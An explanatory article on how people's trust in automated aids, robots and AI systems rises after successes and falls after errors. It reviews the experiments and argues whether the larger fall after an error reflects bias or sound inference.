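# How trust in AI changes with repeated use and after errors

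## What trust in a machine is and how its changes are measured

People's trust in an automated aid changes as they use it. It may rise when an autopilot holds its course and fall when a chatbot gets a date wrong. Psychologists and engineers began to study these changes in earnest in the 1980s, first in simulated factories and later with robots, cars and language models. The most familiar finding, called the negativity asymmetry, is that one error usually lowers trust by more than one success raises it.

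Trusting a machine too much or too little does harm. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See that shaped much of the later research, gives an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

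### Trust, reliance, reliability and self-confidence

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Other researchers have defined it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the act of doing so. Lee and See prefer to call it an attitude, which is shaped by a person's beliefs about a system and in turn shapes the intention to use it, because trust is only one of the things that affect what people do.

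Reliance is what a user does with the system, such as accepting its advice or letting it act. Some researchers use the word only for not intervening when the system is silent, and call it compliance when a user acts on an alarm or recommendation, but the broad sense is more convenient because it covers both. Reliability, written r, is the share of cases in which the system is right, so a system that gives 80 correct answers in 100 has r = 0.8. Self-confidence is the user's belief in their ability to do the task without the system.

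Trust in a machine can fall while reliance on it rises, so someone who records only behavior can conclude that trust rose when it fell. For example, a woman trusts her navigation app after months of correct directions, but ignores it when she drives to work in the town where she grew up, because she knows a shorter way. On holiday in a foreign city, the same app sends her into two closed roads in one evening. She now trusts it less but follows its every turn, because otherwise she would have to guess.

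Reliance also depends on self-confidence, which was high at home and low abroad. Lee and See describe a study that found a related effect of self-confidence. A navigation aid's errors lowered trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Limited time and the effort required can also keep people from using a machine they trust. For example, an operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

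### One score at the end, or a rating after every trial

For decades most researchers measured trust once, with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, call this the snapshot view. A snapshot can show whether people who worked with a 90% reliable aid trust it more than people who worked with a 70% reliable one, but it cannot show how either group's trust changed during the experiment.

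Two users, Ana and Ben, might each work with an aid for 40 trials and report a trust of 60 out of 100 on the final questionnaire. Ana started at 40 and gained about half a point per trial over a steady run of correct answers. Ben started at 85, stayed there for most of the session, and lost 25 points after two errors near the end. Although their final scores are the same, Ana's trust is still rising and Ben's has just dropped sharply, so they would probably treat the next recommendation differently.

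A second questionnaire at the start would distinguish Ana from Ben, but it would not show how much a single error lowers trust. Suppose a third user's trust rises from 50 to 65 over 39 steps, 35 after successes and four after errors. Trust could have risen by 1 point after each success and fallen by 5 after each error (35 − 20 = 15), or it could have risen and fallen by equal steps of about 0.48 points ((35 − 4) × 0.48 ≈ 15). The two scores therefore can't show whether an error lowers trust five times as much as a success raises it or by the same amount.

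Researchers can separate these cases by collecting a trust rating after every trial. Yang and colleagues define a trust adjustment as a person's reported trust after one trial minus their reported trust after the previous trial. Forty ratings yield 39 adjustments, and researchers can match each one to the success or error that came just before it.

### Lee and Moray's pasteurization plant

The first clear record of trust over time comes from an experiment that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. According to Yang and colleagues, participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction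 Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024) quotes the question as "Overall, how much do you trust the system?"

On trials 26 and 40, a pump stopped responding accurately. Raeth and Reising (1998) describe this kind of fault in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report on which Lee and Moray both commented. The pump delivered more or less than the operator had asked for, by an amount that varied at random around an average of 15, 20, 30 or 35%. With a 30% fault, an operator who set the pump to 50 would get something like 35 or 65. The participants were inexperienced.

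Trust rose gently while the pump worked and dropped steeply after each of the two faults. Lee and See, looking back on the experiment, describe a decline that was largest at first, with a smaller effect lasting over the following trials, and then a gradual recovery that stopped short of the old level. They suggest that one reason trust did not fully recover is that an operator who has switched a pump to manual no longer sees how the automatic controller performs, and so has little chance to learn that it works again.

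Lee and Moray's experiment shows very well how trust changes over time, and they fitted an equation to the results in which trust depends on its own previous value, the plant's output and the faults. The experiment is a weaker measure of how much one error lowers trust, because there were only two faults and they may not have been alike. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a dissertation whose first experiment appears to be the same one, mentions "transient and continuous faults", so one of the two probably lasted longer than a single trial.

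### Ratings, stakes and accepted advice

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (2021), a review of the field's methods, lists thirty measures, some of them physiological. Most of the research on repeated use described below measures trust by people's ratings and by whether they accept the machine's advice. Measures that involve staking money are less common.

Researchers can measure trust by asking users to rate it. Yang and colleagues showed 75 people a long series of pictures and then gave them 40 choices between a picture from the series and a new one. On each trial, a person chose, saw an automated aid's recommendation, chose again, and learned whether the final answer was correct. The person then marked a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", and the researchers converted the mark to a number from 0 to 100. A single rating takes seconds, so people can give one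 after every trial, whereas few people would complete the most widely used questionnaire, which has 12 items, 40 times.

A rating depends on how well people can judge their own trust, and two people may mean different things by 70 out of 100. Trust adjustments partly avoid these problems because they compare each person only with themselves. But the scale still limits them. A user at 95 can gain only 5 points but lose 95, so some of the asymmetry between gains and losses may come from the scale itself.

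Asking people to rate their trust may also change their answers. Someone who must rate an aid after every trial has a reason to watch it more closely, and may feel that a visible error calls for a lower rating. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, tested whether a trust questionnaire affects reliance. In their experiment, 149 people judged patterns with the help of an AI. Some filled in the questionnaire before the first block of the task and others before the second, and some received a short version and others a long one. Neither timing nor length affected how often people agreed with the AI. This is reassuring about a single questionnaire, but the experiment did not test ratings after every trial, which demand far more of a user's attention, and it measured the effect on reliance, not on later ratings.

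Dekarske and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by letting participants report their trust without being prompted. Their 65 participants directed a simulated robot arm on a space station and could move a trust slider whenever they liked. They point out that a rating at fixed intervals cannot identify which event in the interval changed a person's trust, whereas a slider movement right after an error can. But when the slider doesn't move, it is hard to tell whether trust is steady or the participant is busy with the robot. In the study, whether the arm had succeeded did little to explain when people moved the slider.

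Trust can also be measured by how much money people will stake on a machine, rather than by what they say about it. In the trust game, which economists devised for pairs of people, a participant receives a sum and may send some of it to a partner, knowing that the amount sent may triple. Researchers have replaced the partner with a machine and taken the amount sent as a sign of trust. They can similarly use a bet on the aid's next answer, or the price a user would pay to see it. Money gives people a reason to respond truthfully, but their responses then also depend on their attitude to risk. At even odds, someone who is indifferent to risk will stake everything as soon as they think the aid is more likely right than wrong, so their belief that it is right could fall from 90% to 60% without changing the stake. The trust game is also usually played after the work with the aid is over, so it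 too measures trust at only one point in time.

Acceptance of advice is the measure closest to what matters in practice, and researchers can record it without interrupting anyone. The simplest version counts how often the user's final answer matches the aid's, but this is badly misleading because the two can agree by chance. If a user and an aid are each right 80% of the time on two-choice questions, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) even if the user never looks at the advice. A better version records the user's own answer first and counts only the trials on which the two disagree. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the term "switch rate" for the share of these trials on which the user changes to the AI's answer. However, only 32% of trials in the example would count, and each gives only a yes or no. Researchers have to average over a block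 of trials to get a smooth measure, which makes it harder to see what happens right after an error, the moment of interest.

Whether people accept a machine's advice depends on more than trust. Busy people accept advice because they have no attention to spare, and people who see a high risk tend to rely on their own judgment. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people took advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. Schrills and colleagues found that participants' trust ratings correlated only weakly with their reliance, which instead followed the reliability figure in the instructions. A drop in trust ratings after an error therefore does not show that people have stopped using the aid, and a study that reports only trust or only reliance does not establish the other.

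### The systems and the sessions behind the evidence

The first studies used process-control plants like Lee and Moray's. Much of the trial-by-trial data now comes from decision aids, such as the picture-recognition aid, because a computer can run a trial in seconds. For robots, *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) used data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. The participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, in a session of about an hour. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) reports two driving-simulator studies that followed trust in an automated car during error-free early use and around malfunctions and requests that the driver take over.

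Studies of language models are newer and mostly measure reliance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a real model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the correct answer always, half the time or never in the first four conversations. The main measures were whether people changed their answers and how much their confidence shifted. Open conversation gives users much more information than a line reading "left" or "right", and gives the model more ways to persuade them.

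Most of these experiments last about an hour or less, though Lee and Moray's lasted three days. Most also use a simulated aid whose errors the experimenter has scheduled. This makes the measurement possible because the researcher knows r exactly and knows on which trial each error occurred. But it also reduces the harm that the definition of trust requires. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, participants earned a bonus of one to five dollars depending on their performance, so following a wrong recommendation could cost them a few dollars at most.

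## How much trust falls after an error and rises after a success

The negativity asymmetry is the claim that a single error lowers trust more than a single success raises it. Trust can still rise overall, because most automated aids succeed far more often than they fail, and many small gains can outweigh a few large losses. Lee and Moray's experiment had only two pump faults, too few to measure the asymmetry well. The picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues produced many more errors.

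### Six kinds of trial

The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then wrote about four famous people for four minutes to keep the later memory test from being too easy. In the 40 trials that followed, the aid was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The researchers told everyone that the aid was imperfect, but not how often it was wrong. Since there were only two possible answers, participants could work out from the feedback on their final answer whether the aid had been right.

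In each trial, the person's first answer, the aid's recommendation and the person's final answer could each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible patterns. Two of them almost never occurred because they required the person to abandon an answer that matched the aid's recommendation. The table gives the average trust adjustment for the other six, in points on the 100-point scale.

| First answer | Aid | Final answer | People who showed the pattern | Mean trust adjustment (standard deviation) |
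|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 72 | +1.6 (1.7) |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 71 | +1.9 (1.3) |
| Right | Right | Right | 73 | +1.2 (1.0) |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 68 | −4.2 (4.2) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 63 | −5.0 (4.6) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 63 | −3.7 (4.4) |

To isolate the effect of the aid's error, Yang and colleagues compared patterns that differ only in whether the aid was right. When people were wrong both before and after the recommendation, trust fell 4.2 points after the aid made an error and rose 1.6 after a success, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. When people were right both times, it fell 3.7 and rose 1.2, a ratio of about 3 to 1. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, here the average difference between each person's fall and rise divided by the standard deviation of those differences) were 0.66 and 0.62, which psychologists usually call medium. If the differences follow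 a bell curve, a d of that size means that roughly three in four people lost more trust after an error than they gained after a success. The falls also varied much more from person to person than the rises did, so relatively few people lost close to the average of about 4 points.

In the 70% group, 12 of the 40 recommendations were wrong, so the asymmetry can occur even when errors are not rare. Errors were rare in Lee and Moray's work and in the later studies by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, whose participants encountered only one or two.

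### When an error costs more and a success earns more

The table also shows that trust fell by 5.0 points after an error if the person had given up a correct answer to follow the aid, but by 3.7 if they had kept their answer (d = 0.36). Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. That may be right, but participants chose whether to follow the aid, and those who followed it probably trusted it more at that moment, so their trust had further to fall. The aid had also harmed them by leading them to give up a correct answer, and trusting it less for that reason is not obviously a bias.

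A success raised trust more when the person would have failed alone. Trust rose by 1.9 points when the aid corrected a wrong first answer and by 1.2 when it confirmed a right one (d = 0.53). Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid against their own performance.

The effects were weaker in the two opposite cases. A correct recommendation raised trust by about the same amount whether the final answer was right or wrong (1.9 against 1.6 points, p = 0.29). Yang and colleagues suggest that people who had needed the aid's help protected their self-esteem by giving it too little credit, but they did not test this. An error lowered trust somewhat more when the person's first answer had been right than when it had been wrong (5.0 against 4.2 points), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

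Neither the aid's reliability nor a person's general readiness to trust machines had a significant effect on how much people adjusted their trust, though the experiment, with 75 people divided among three levels of reliability, may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Reliability did affect final trust, which averaged 56.6 after the last trial in the 70% group, 73.8 in the 80% group and 81.6 in the 90% group. Yang and colleagues conclude that people trusted the less reliable aid less because it made more errors, and that each error reduced trust by about the same amount in all three groups.

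In *User Trust Dynamics* (2017), Yu, Conway and colleagues found that errors changed trust more than successes did, even after they tried to correct for the upper limit of the rating scale. Their 21 participants decided whether drinking glasses on a simulated production line were faulty, with only a warning light to guide them, and rated their trust in the light from 1 to 7 after each decision. When a participant reached 7 and stayed there through further successes, the researchers dropped the later ratings. The correction is partial, because someone at 6 can rise by one point and fall by five, but it shows that ratings stuck at the maximum do not produce the whole effect.

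### One event and a whole history

If an error lowers trust by k times as much as a success raises it, and the aid's reliability is r, then total losses divided by total gains equal k × (1 − r) / r. For a user who gains 1.2 points of trust from each success and loses 3.7 from each error, k is about 3.1. Over 40 trials with a 90% reliable aid, 36 successes add 43.2 points and four errors remove 14.8. Total losses are about a third of total gains, even though each error changes trust about three times as much as a success. With a 70% reliable aid, 28 successes add 33.6 points and 12 errors remove 44.4, so trust falls overall. Gains and losses are equal at a reliability of about 76% (3.7 / 4.9).

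Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, reports the same divergence in a simulation where simulated people and robots follow fixed rules as they share tasks. Kalluri set each robot failure to count 1.5 times as much as a success, but the total trust lost was only 0.31 of the total gained, averaged over all levels of reliability.

Kalluri explains this partly by the rarity of failures, which is nearly a full explanation at high reliability. With k = 1.5 and r = 0.9, the formula gives 0.17, and the simulation gave 0.13. But at r = 0.3, failures outnumber successes by more than two to one, and the formula gives 3.5, whereas the simulation gave 0.53. Something other than success must have been adding trust, and Kalluri points to the model's mechanisms for building and repairing it, which include robots' messages to the people nearby. In one scenario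 with 40% reliable robots, simulated trust began at around 70 and ended at 73, though the teams completed only a third of their tasks successfully. The simulation illustrates why a ratio for single events and a ratio for totals can point in opposite directions, but it is not evidence about how people behave, since Kalluri chose the rules.

### Three regularities and a test with pharmacists

Steps of constant size cannot go on for long. The user above would gain a net 28 points in 40 trials with the 90% reliable aid, so anyone who started at 75 would run off the top of the scale. In related work that Yang and colleagues summarize, Yang and two coauthors proposed three regularities that trust follows over time:

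- Continuity: trust at one moment depends on trust at the moment before.
- Negativity bias: errors move trust by more than successes do. (This is the negativity asymmetry under another name.)
- Stabilization: an average person's trust settles down over repeated use of the same system.

Most of the evidence had come from students and other non-experts doing simple tasks. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, tested all three with 50 licensed pharmacists. Yang is a coauthor, so this is not an independent replication. The pharmacists compared a photograph of a filled medicine bottle with a reference image of the prescribed drug and accepted or rejected it. They did this 100 times without help and 200 times with an AI. After each of the 200, they learned whether the AI had been right and rated their trust in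 it from 0 to 100.

The AI was a real image-recognition model, and the researchers did not make up its errors. It is normally right 98.5% of the time, which would have produced only three errors in 200 trials, so the researchers chose images that lowered its accuracy to about 79%.

Trust changed by an average of 2.98 points after a correct prediction and 15.80 after a wrong one, a ratio of more than 5 to 1. Each successive error moved trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before, so the twentieth moved it about 8 points less than the first. The effect of correct predictions also shrank, by about 0.04 points each time. Trust ratings one trial apart correlated strongly, and the correlation weakened as the gap between them grew.

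It is not clear why pharmacists' trust fell almost four times as far after an error as that of people in the picture experiment. One plausible reason is that the pharmacists had both images in front of them and could see that the AI was wrong, whereas the others were relying on a hazy memory. The size of the fall varies a good deal between settings anyway. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of risk and automation failures, found that one failure during a drive lowered trust by an average of 31 to 35% from the level people had reported just before it, again with wide differences between individuals.

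Kim and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test whether the timing of the AI's advice matters. In one block of 100 trials, the AI's reading was on the screen from the start. In another, the AI gave no output unless the pharmacist's decision contradicted its reading, and then it prompted the pharmacist to confirm or change the decision. Trust changed much more after these interruptions (about 16 points) than after trials without one (about 3). This is mostly because the pharmacists were usually right, so the AI was usually wrong when it disagreed with them. By the published counts, roughly four in five interruptions were errors.

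A fairer comparison looks only at one kind of error, the AI's rejection of a correctly filled bottle. After this error, trust fell 18.1 points when the AI interrupted a pharmacist who had decided correctly, 16.0 when the AI's reading had been visible all along, and 10.8 when the pharmacist had made the same mistake. The last figure comes from few cases, and Kim and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory because the pharmacists' own decisions determined which group each trial fell into. Still, it agrees with the near-significant result in the picture experiment that an error reduces trust more when the user already had the right answer.

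The evidence that trust carries over from one judgment to the next and stabilizes with use is weaker than the evidence that it falls more after an error than it rises after a success. One person's successive ratings will resemble each other even if that person learns nothing, because some people habitually give high marks and others low ones. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) make this point about their own data in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Their 68 nurses and physicians judged an AI's advice on 21 fictional patients, and a rating one point higher on one case was associated with a rating 0.27 points higher on the next, on a seven-point scale. They leave open whether this was due to memory of the AI's record or a stable style of answering.

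Trust in Yu and colleagues' warning lights leveled off after 13 trials when the light was always right, after 20 to 25 when it was right 80 or 90% of the time, and after 26 when it was right 70% of the time. Each light was used for only 30 trials, so there was little time to check that trust had settled. In the clinicians' study, one group's trust kept drifting down across the 21 cases while the other group's held steady, even though both saw ten correct and eleven incorrect recommendations. The groups differed in which cases they saw, where some of the errors came, and whether they had a time limit, so any of these could be the cause.

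Nearly all of these results are ratings of trust. Kim and colleagues did not analyze whether a pharmacist whose trust had just dropped by 16 points went on to ignore the AI's next warning. Jones and colleagues measured reliance in conversations with language models. People's reliance was high in the first conversations, rather than growing gradually as a model proved helpful, and it fell only when they saw evidence that the model was wrong. This fits the asymmetry in the ratings, but people who already accept most of a model's advice have little room to accept more, so the result is weak evidence of how much weight they gave to each success.

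### Studies that do not find the asymmetry

Tsumura and Yamada (2023), in *Making an agent's trust stable in a series of success and failure*, found that trust fell and rose by nearly equal amounts. Their 198 participants watched videos of an animated character that tried to name the animals in pictures. It got three right, then three wrong, and kept alternating for five sets, with participants filling in an 11-item trust questionnaire after each set. Half the participants saw a version that reacted to its results with gestures and remarks meant to convey empathy. In the plain version, average trust went from 57.7 to 21.9, up to 61.0, down to 25.2 and back up to 57.9, on a scale from 11 to 77. The two falls averaged 35.8 points and the two rises 35.9. In the version with empathy, the swings were smaller but still close to equal (28.0 down and 26.7 up). Tsumura and Yamada had predicted that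 trust would be slower to rise after mistakes, but report that the data did not support this.

Trust returned to its starting level, which counts against the asymmetry. The equal size of the falls and rises is not separate evidence, because it follows from that return. If three errors lowered trust more than three successes raised it, each cycle should have ended lower than the last, and in the plain version this did not happen. One possible reason is that the character was always entirely right or entirely wrong within a set, so participants may have rated the set they had just watched rather than the character's whole record. Tsumura and Yamada interpret the result in a similar way. Another possible reason is that participants were only watching. They had no task of their own that a wrong answer could spoil, so they lacked the exposure to harm that Lee and See's definition of trust requires.

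*Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2025) reports a more puzzling result. Its 42 participants watched an industrial robot arm move toward one of six colored squares and tried to guess which one as early as possible. A display on the robot showed 28 of them eyes or arrows that pointed to the target in advance, and stayed blank for the other 14. The first block of 12 trials had no errors, the second had 12 correct trials and two in which the eyes or arrows pointed to the wrong square, and the third again had no errors. Trust fell after the first block, rose after the second, which contained the errors, and rose again after the third.

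Most participants did not experience the blocks as the researchers had planned. Only 9 of the 28 who saw eyes or arrows noticed that these had ever been wrong, and those with a blank display had no such errors to notice, yet trust followed the same course in all the groups. Eleven participants described the arm as faulty because it did not travel to its target in a straight line. One thought it was faking a movement toward the wrong square. The arm was working correctly, but in the first block its odd path probably looked like a series of failures, and trust recovered as people got used to it.

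Even if everyone had noticed the two errors, a rise in trust over the second block would be consistent with an error lowering trust more than a success raises it. The questionnaire came at the end of the block, so it measured the combined effect of 12 successes and two errors. With the step sizes from the picture experiment, the successes would add 14.4 points on a 100-point scale and the errors would remove 7.4, a net gain of 7. Only the fall after the first block needs a special explanation, and the participants' comments about the arm provide a fairly good one.

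Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, question whether people give errors a fixed extra weight. Over 50 trials, 200 people saw an AI's answer to a simple visual question and its stated confidence, then judged whether the AI was right. The question had no real answer, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant. Li and Steyvers used these judgments to estimate learning rates, or how strongly a given surprise changes a person's beliefs about the AI, separately for trials on which the AI was right and wrong. The rates differed substantially, and they conclude that people gave priority to the most informative surprises.

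These rates can't be compared directly with a fall of 4 or 16 points, because they describe how people revised their predictions about an AI that was right only half the time, and participants never rated their trust. But if people give the most weight to the most informative outcomes, an unexpected success could sometimes affect them more than an error.

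## Whether the larger fall is a bias or a sound inference

Researchers often treat the negativity asymmetry as a bias, and one common name for it, negativity bias, takes this for granted. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. One error lowers trust by more than one success raises it.
2. An unbiased learner would move by the same amount after an error as after a success.
3. Therefore, people who use automated aids are biased against errors.

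Most of the experiments support the claim that trust falls more after an error than it rises after a success, but this doesn't by itself show bias. Someone who gives errors and successes equal weight will show the same pattern if the aid has been right more often than wrong.

### The plain counting rule

The simplest way to estimate an aid's reliability is to divide its correct answers by its total answers. After nine successes and one error, the estimate is 9/10, or 0.90. Another success would raise it to 10/11, or 0.909, while another error would lower it to 9/11, or 0.818. The error changes the estimate by 0.082, nine times the 0.009 change from the success, even though the rule weights every answer equally and so has no bias.

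The difference comes from what the user already expected. Someone who thinks an aid is right 90% of the time learns little from another correct answer, because they were nearly sure it would be correct. After s successes and f errors in n answers, one more success raises the estimated success rate by f / (n(n + 1)), and one more error lowers it by s / (n(n + 1)). The fall is therefore s / f times the rise, where s / f is the number of successes per error so far.

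| Record so far | Estimate | After one more success | After one more error | Fall divided by rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.818 | 9 |
| 7 right, 3 wrong | 0.700 | 0.727 | 0.636 | 2.3 |
| 5 right, 5 wrong | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 1 |
| 3 right, 7 wrong | 0.300 | 0.364 | 0.273 | 0.4 |

When an aid is usually wrong, a success changes the estimate of its reliability more than an error does. A longer record with the same share of successes makes both changes smaller but keeps their ratio the same. One more error lowers the estimate by 0.082 after 9 successes and 1 error, but by 0.009 after 90 successes and 10 errors.

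The order of events doesn't affect the final estimate, because the rule uses only the totals. With eight successes and two errors, the estimate ends at 0.80 either way. If the errors come first, it starts at 0 and climbs. If they come last, it stays at 1 for eight answers, then drops to 0.89 and 0.80. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes the same property in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Independent pieces of evidence lead to the same belief whether a person considers them one at a time or all at once. So if order affects people's final trust, they are not simply counting successes and errors, though this may be sensible if the aid itself could have changed.

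Real users start with some expectation, which the rule can represent as imaginary answers. Someone who expects a new aid to be right 80% of the time, as firmly as if they had already seen five answers, starts with four successes and one error. Guo and Yang's weighted counting model works this way. Even if their model weights successes and errors equally, an error moves trust more than a success once the successes counted outnumber the errors.

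### The ratio that settled trust requires

A more general result doesn't depend on counting. Suppose someone has used an aid of constant reliability r for so long that their trust has reached its plateau. It still rises after successes and falls after errors, but over many trials it goes nowhere, so total gains must equal total losses. Successes make up a share r of the trials and errors a share 1 − r, which gives

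r × average rise = (1 − r) × average fall.

The average fall must therefore be r / (1 − r) times the average rise. This ratio is 2.3 for an aid that is right 70% of the time, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%.

Once trust has settled, its rises and falls must balance, so the ratio of the average fall after an error to the average rise after a correct answer depends only on the aid's reliability. This holds for any way of learning, biased or not. A bias would show in the level at which trust settles. For example, a user who counts every error three times will settle at an estimate of about 57% for an aid that is right 80% of the time, but their average fall will still be four times their average rise.

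In the picture-recognition experiment, errors moved trust about 2.6 to 3 times as much as successes. Yang and colleagues do not compare this with r / (1 − r), the ratio that settled trust requires. Across their three groups the aid was right about 80% of the time, which gives a required ratio of 4, so the measured asymmetry is, if anything, smaller than an unbiased user would show. This is only a rough check, because it pools groups whose required ratios range from 2.3 to 9, and trust may not have settled in 40 trials. A trust rating is also not a probability, so someone who is certain that an aid is right 80% of the time might not mark the line at 80.

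The pharmacists' ratio of more than 5 to 1 can't show whether the larger fall is a bias, although it looks like better evidence of one. Their AI was right about 79% of the time, so trust would hold steady if each fall were only 3.8 times as large as each rise. But the reported figures are probably not simple averages of rises and falls. If they were, a pharmacist would lose about one point of trust per trial, which could hardly continue for 200 trials on a 100-point scale.

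### Hidden faults and costly errors

Plain counting treats each answer as independent of the last, but machines break, and a broken machine keeps making errors. The faulty pump in Lee and Moray's plant is an example. Suppose a user thinks there is a 95% chance that an aid is sound and right 99% of the time, and a 5% chance that it has a fault and is right only half the time. They give the next answer a 0.966 probability of being correct. A correct answer raises this to 0.977. An error instead makes a fault more likely than not and lowers the probability to 0.635. A user who only counted, and had reached the same 0.966 after 28 successes and one error, would lower their estimate only to 0.933 after another error. A steep fall after one error can therefore be reasonable, even after a long run of successes.

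The possibility of a fault makes both the rise in trust after a correct answer and the fall after an error larger, but the fall is still 28 times the rise, as it is for the user who counts. People who revise a probability consistently cannot expect the next answer to raise or lower it on average, because then they should have changed it already. If b is the probability they give to a correct answer, b × rise must equal (1 − b) × fall, so the fall is b / (1 − b) times the rise. This holds whatever they believe about how the machine works, as long as they do not expect it to improve or wear out between answers.

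A larger fall in trust can be a sound inference even after a single encounter. McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust* describes 21 studies, with nearly 12,000 people, by Roberts, Levine and Risen. After dealing with one stranger, people lost about twice as much trust in the next if the first had let them down as they gained if the first had proved trustworthy. A consistent learner would do the same if they started out believing that two in three strangers can be trusted. Roberts, too, describes the effect partly as people updating their beliefs about a population, though dislike of being exploited also contributes.

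Another defense of the larger fall is that errors often do more harm than successes do good, but this defense is weaker than it may seem. Suppose a correct answer saves a minute and a wrong one wastes 20. The aid is worth using only if it is right more than 20 times in 21, or about 95% of the time. But its expected benefit changes in proportion to changes in its estimated reliability, so more harmful errors enlarge both the rise after a success and the fall after an error, without changing their ratio.

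The harm that errors do matters more for deciding whether to use an aid than for estimating its accuracy. If that harm makes an aid worth using only when it is right at least 95% of the time, a user who has seen 48 correct answers in 50 should use it, because they estimate its accuracy at 96%. One more error lowers the estimate to 94%, so they should stop, whereas one more success would not change what they do. People can also learn from an error how much harm errors do, which they can't learn from a success.

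### Slovic's asymmetry principle and informative behavior

Outside research on machines, the idea that trust is easier to destroy than to create became known as the asymmetry principle after Slovic, in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), applied it to the people who manage hazards such as nuclear power. Slovic and colleagues showed participants 45 pieces of good or bad news about the management of a nuclear plant and asked how much each would change their trust. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, reanalyzed the answers, which ran from −7 to +7. Bad news lowered trust by an average of 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, also found that bad news had a larger effect than good news in a British survey of 396 people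 about genetically modified food.

Slovic did not attribute conflicts over risk to public irrationality. One of his explanations for the asymmetry is that bad events tend to be specific, while good ones are indistinct. An accident is clearly one event, but it is hard to say how many good events a safe day at a nuclear plant contains.

Eiser and White compared the effects on trust of single events and general policies, which cover many occasions. On a scale from −3 to +3, a bad event at a nuclear plant lowered trust by 1.55 and a good event raised it by 0.83, whereas bad and good policies changed it almost equally (1.68 and 1.69). This suggests that people respond partly to how informative news is, not only to whether it is bad. Among Slovic's original items, however, bad policies still changed trust more than good ones (4.35 against 3.64).

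Psychologists call information diagnostic when it helps to tell one kind of person from another. Skowronski and Carlston found in 1987 that bad behavior tends to be more diagnostic of morality than good behavior is, while good behavior tends to be more diagnostic of ability. Eiser and White quote their example of a person who once stole money and so "probably belongs in the dishonest category". Honest people hardly ever steal, but even dishonest people behave honestly most of the time. If a dishonest person would steal on one occasion in ten and an honest person on one in a thousand, a theft multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 100, while an occasion without a theft lowers them by only about 10%. A brilliant chess move is diagnostic of ability because weak players rarely find one, whereas even strong players make plenty of ordinary moves.

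Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov (2013), in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, traced both patterns to how rare people think a behavior is. Participants gave more weight to rare behavior, whether it was highly skillful or highly immoral. A good aid's errors are rare, so the same principle predicts a larger fall in trust after an error, and a larger rise after a success when an aid usually fails. Li and Steyvers' finding that people learned most from the most informative outcomes fits this account.

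Rarity does not fully explain the larger fall in trust. Eiser and White also told participants that 12 events had happened either in the nuclear industry or in the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. For the pharmaceutical industry, good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it. If people weighed news only by how surprising it was, bad news should have counted for more in the industry with the better reputation.

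Eiser and White's explanation is that people accept news that fits their existing attitudes and find reasons to discount the rest. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) likewise reports two surveys in which both the type of news and people's initial trust mattered. The tendency to discount conflicting news is probably weaker with automated aids, because users who have just seen an aid give a wrong answer cannot easily doubt that it happened.

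### Evidence that some bias remains

Real users may still be biased, even though an unbiased learner would also show the asymmetry. Yang and colleagues conclude that people are rational "only to a certain extent" when they adjust their trust. Their evidence is that trust falls more when the final answer is wrong (outcome bias) and rises more when the person would have failed alone (the contrast effect).

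A user who only counted the aid's right and wrong recommendations would show neither effect. The aid determines its recommendation but not the final answer, so a wrong recommendation is the same evidence about its reliability whether or not the user follows it. Trust ratings therefore reflect more than an estimate of reliability. But this doesn't show that people give errors too much weight overall, because one of the two effects makes successes count for more.

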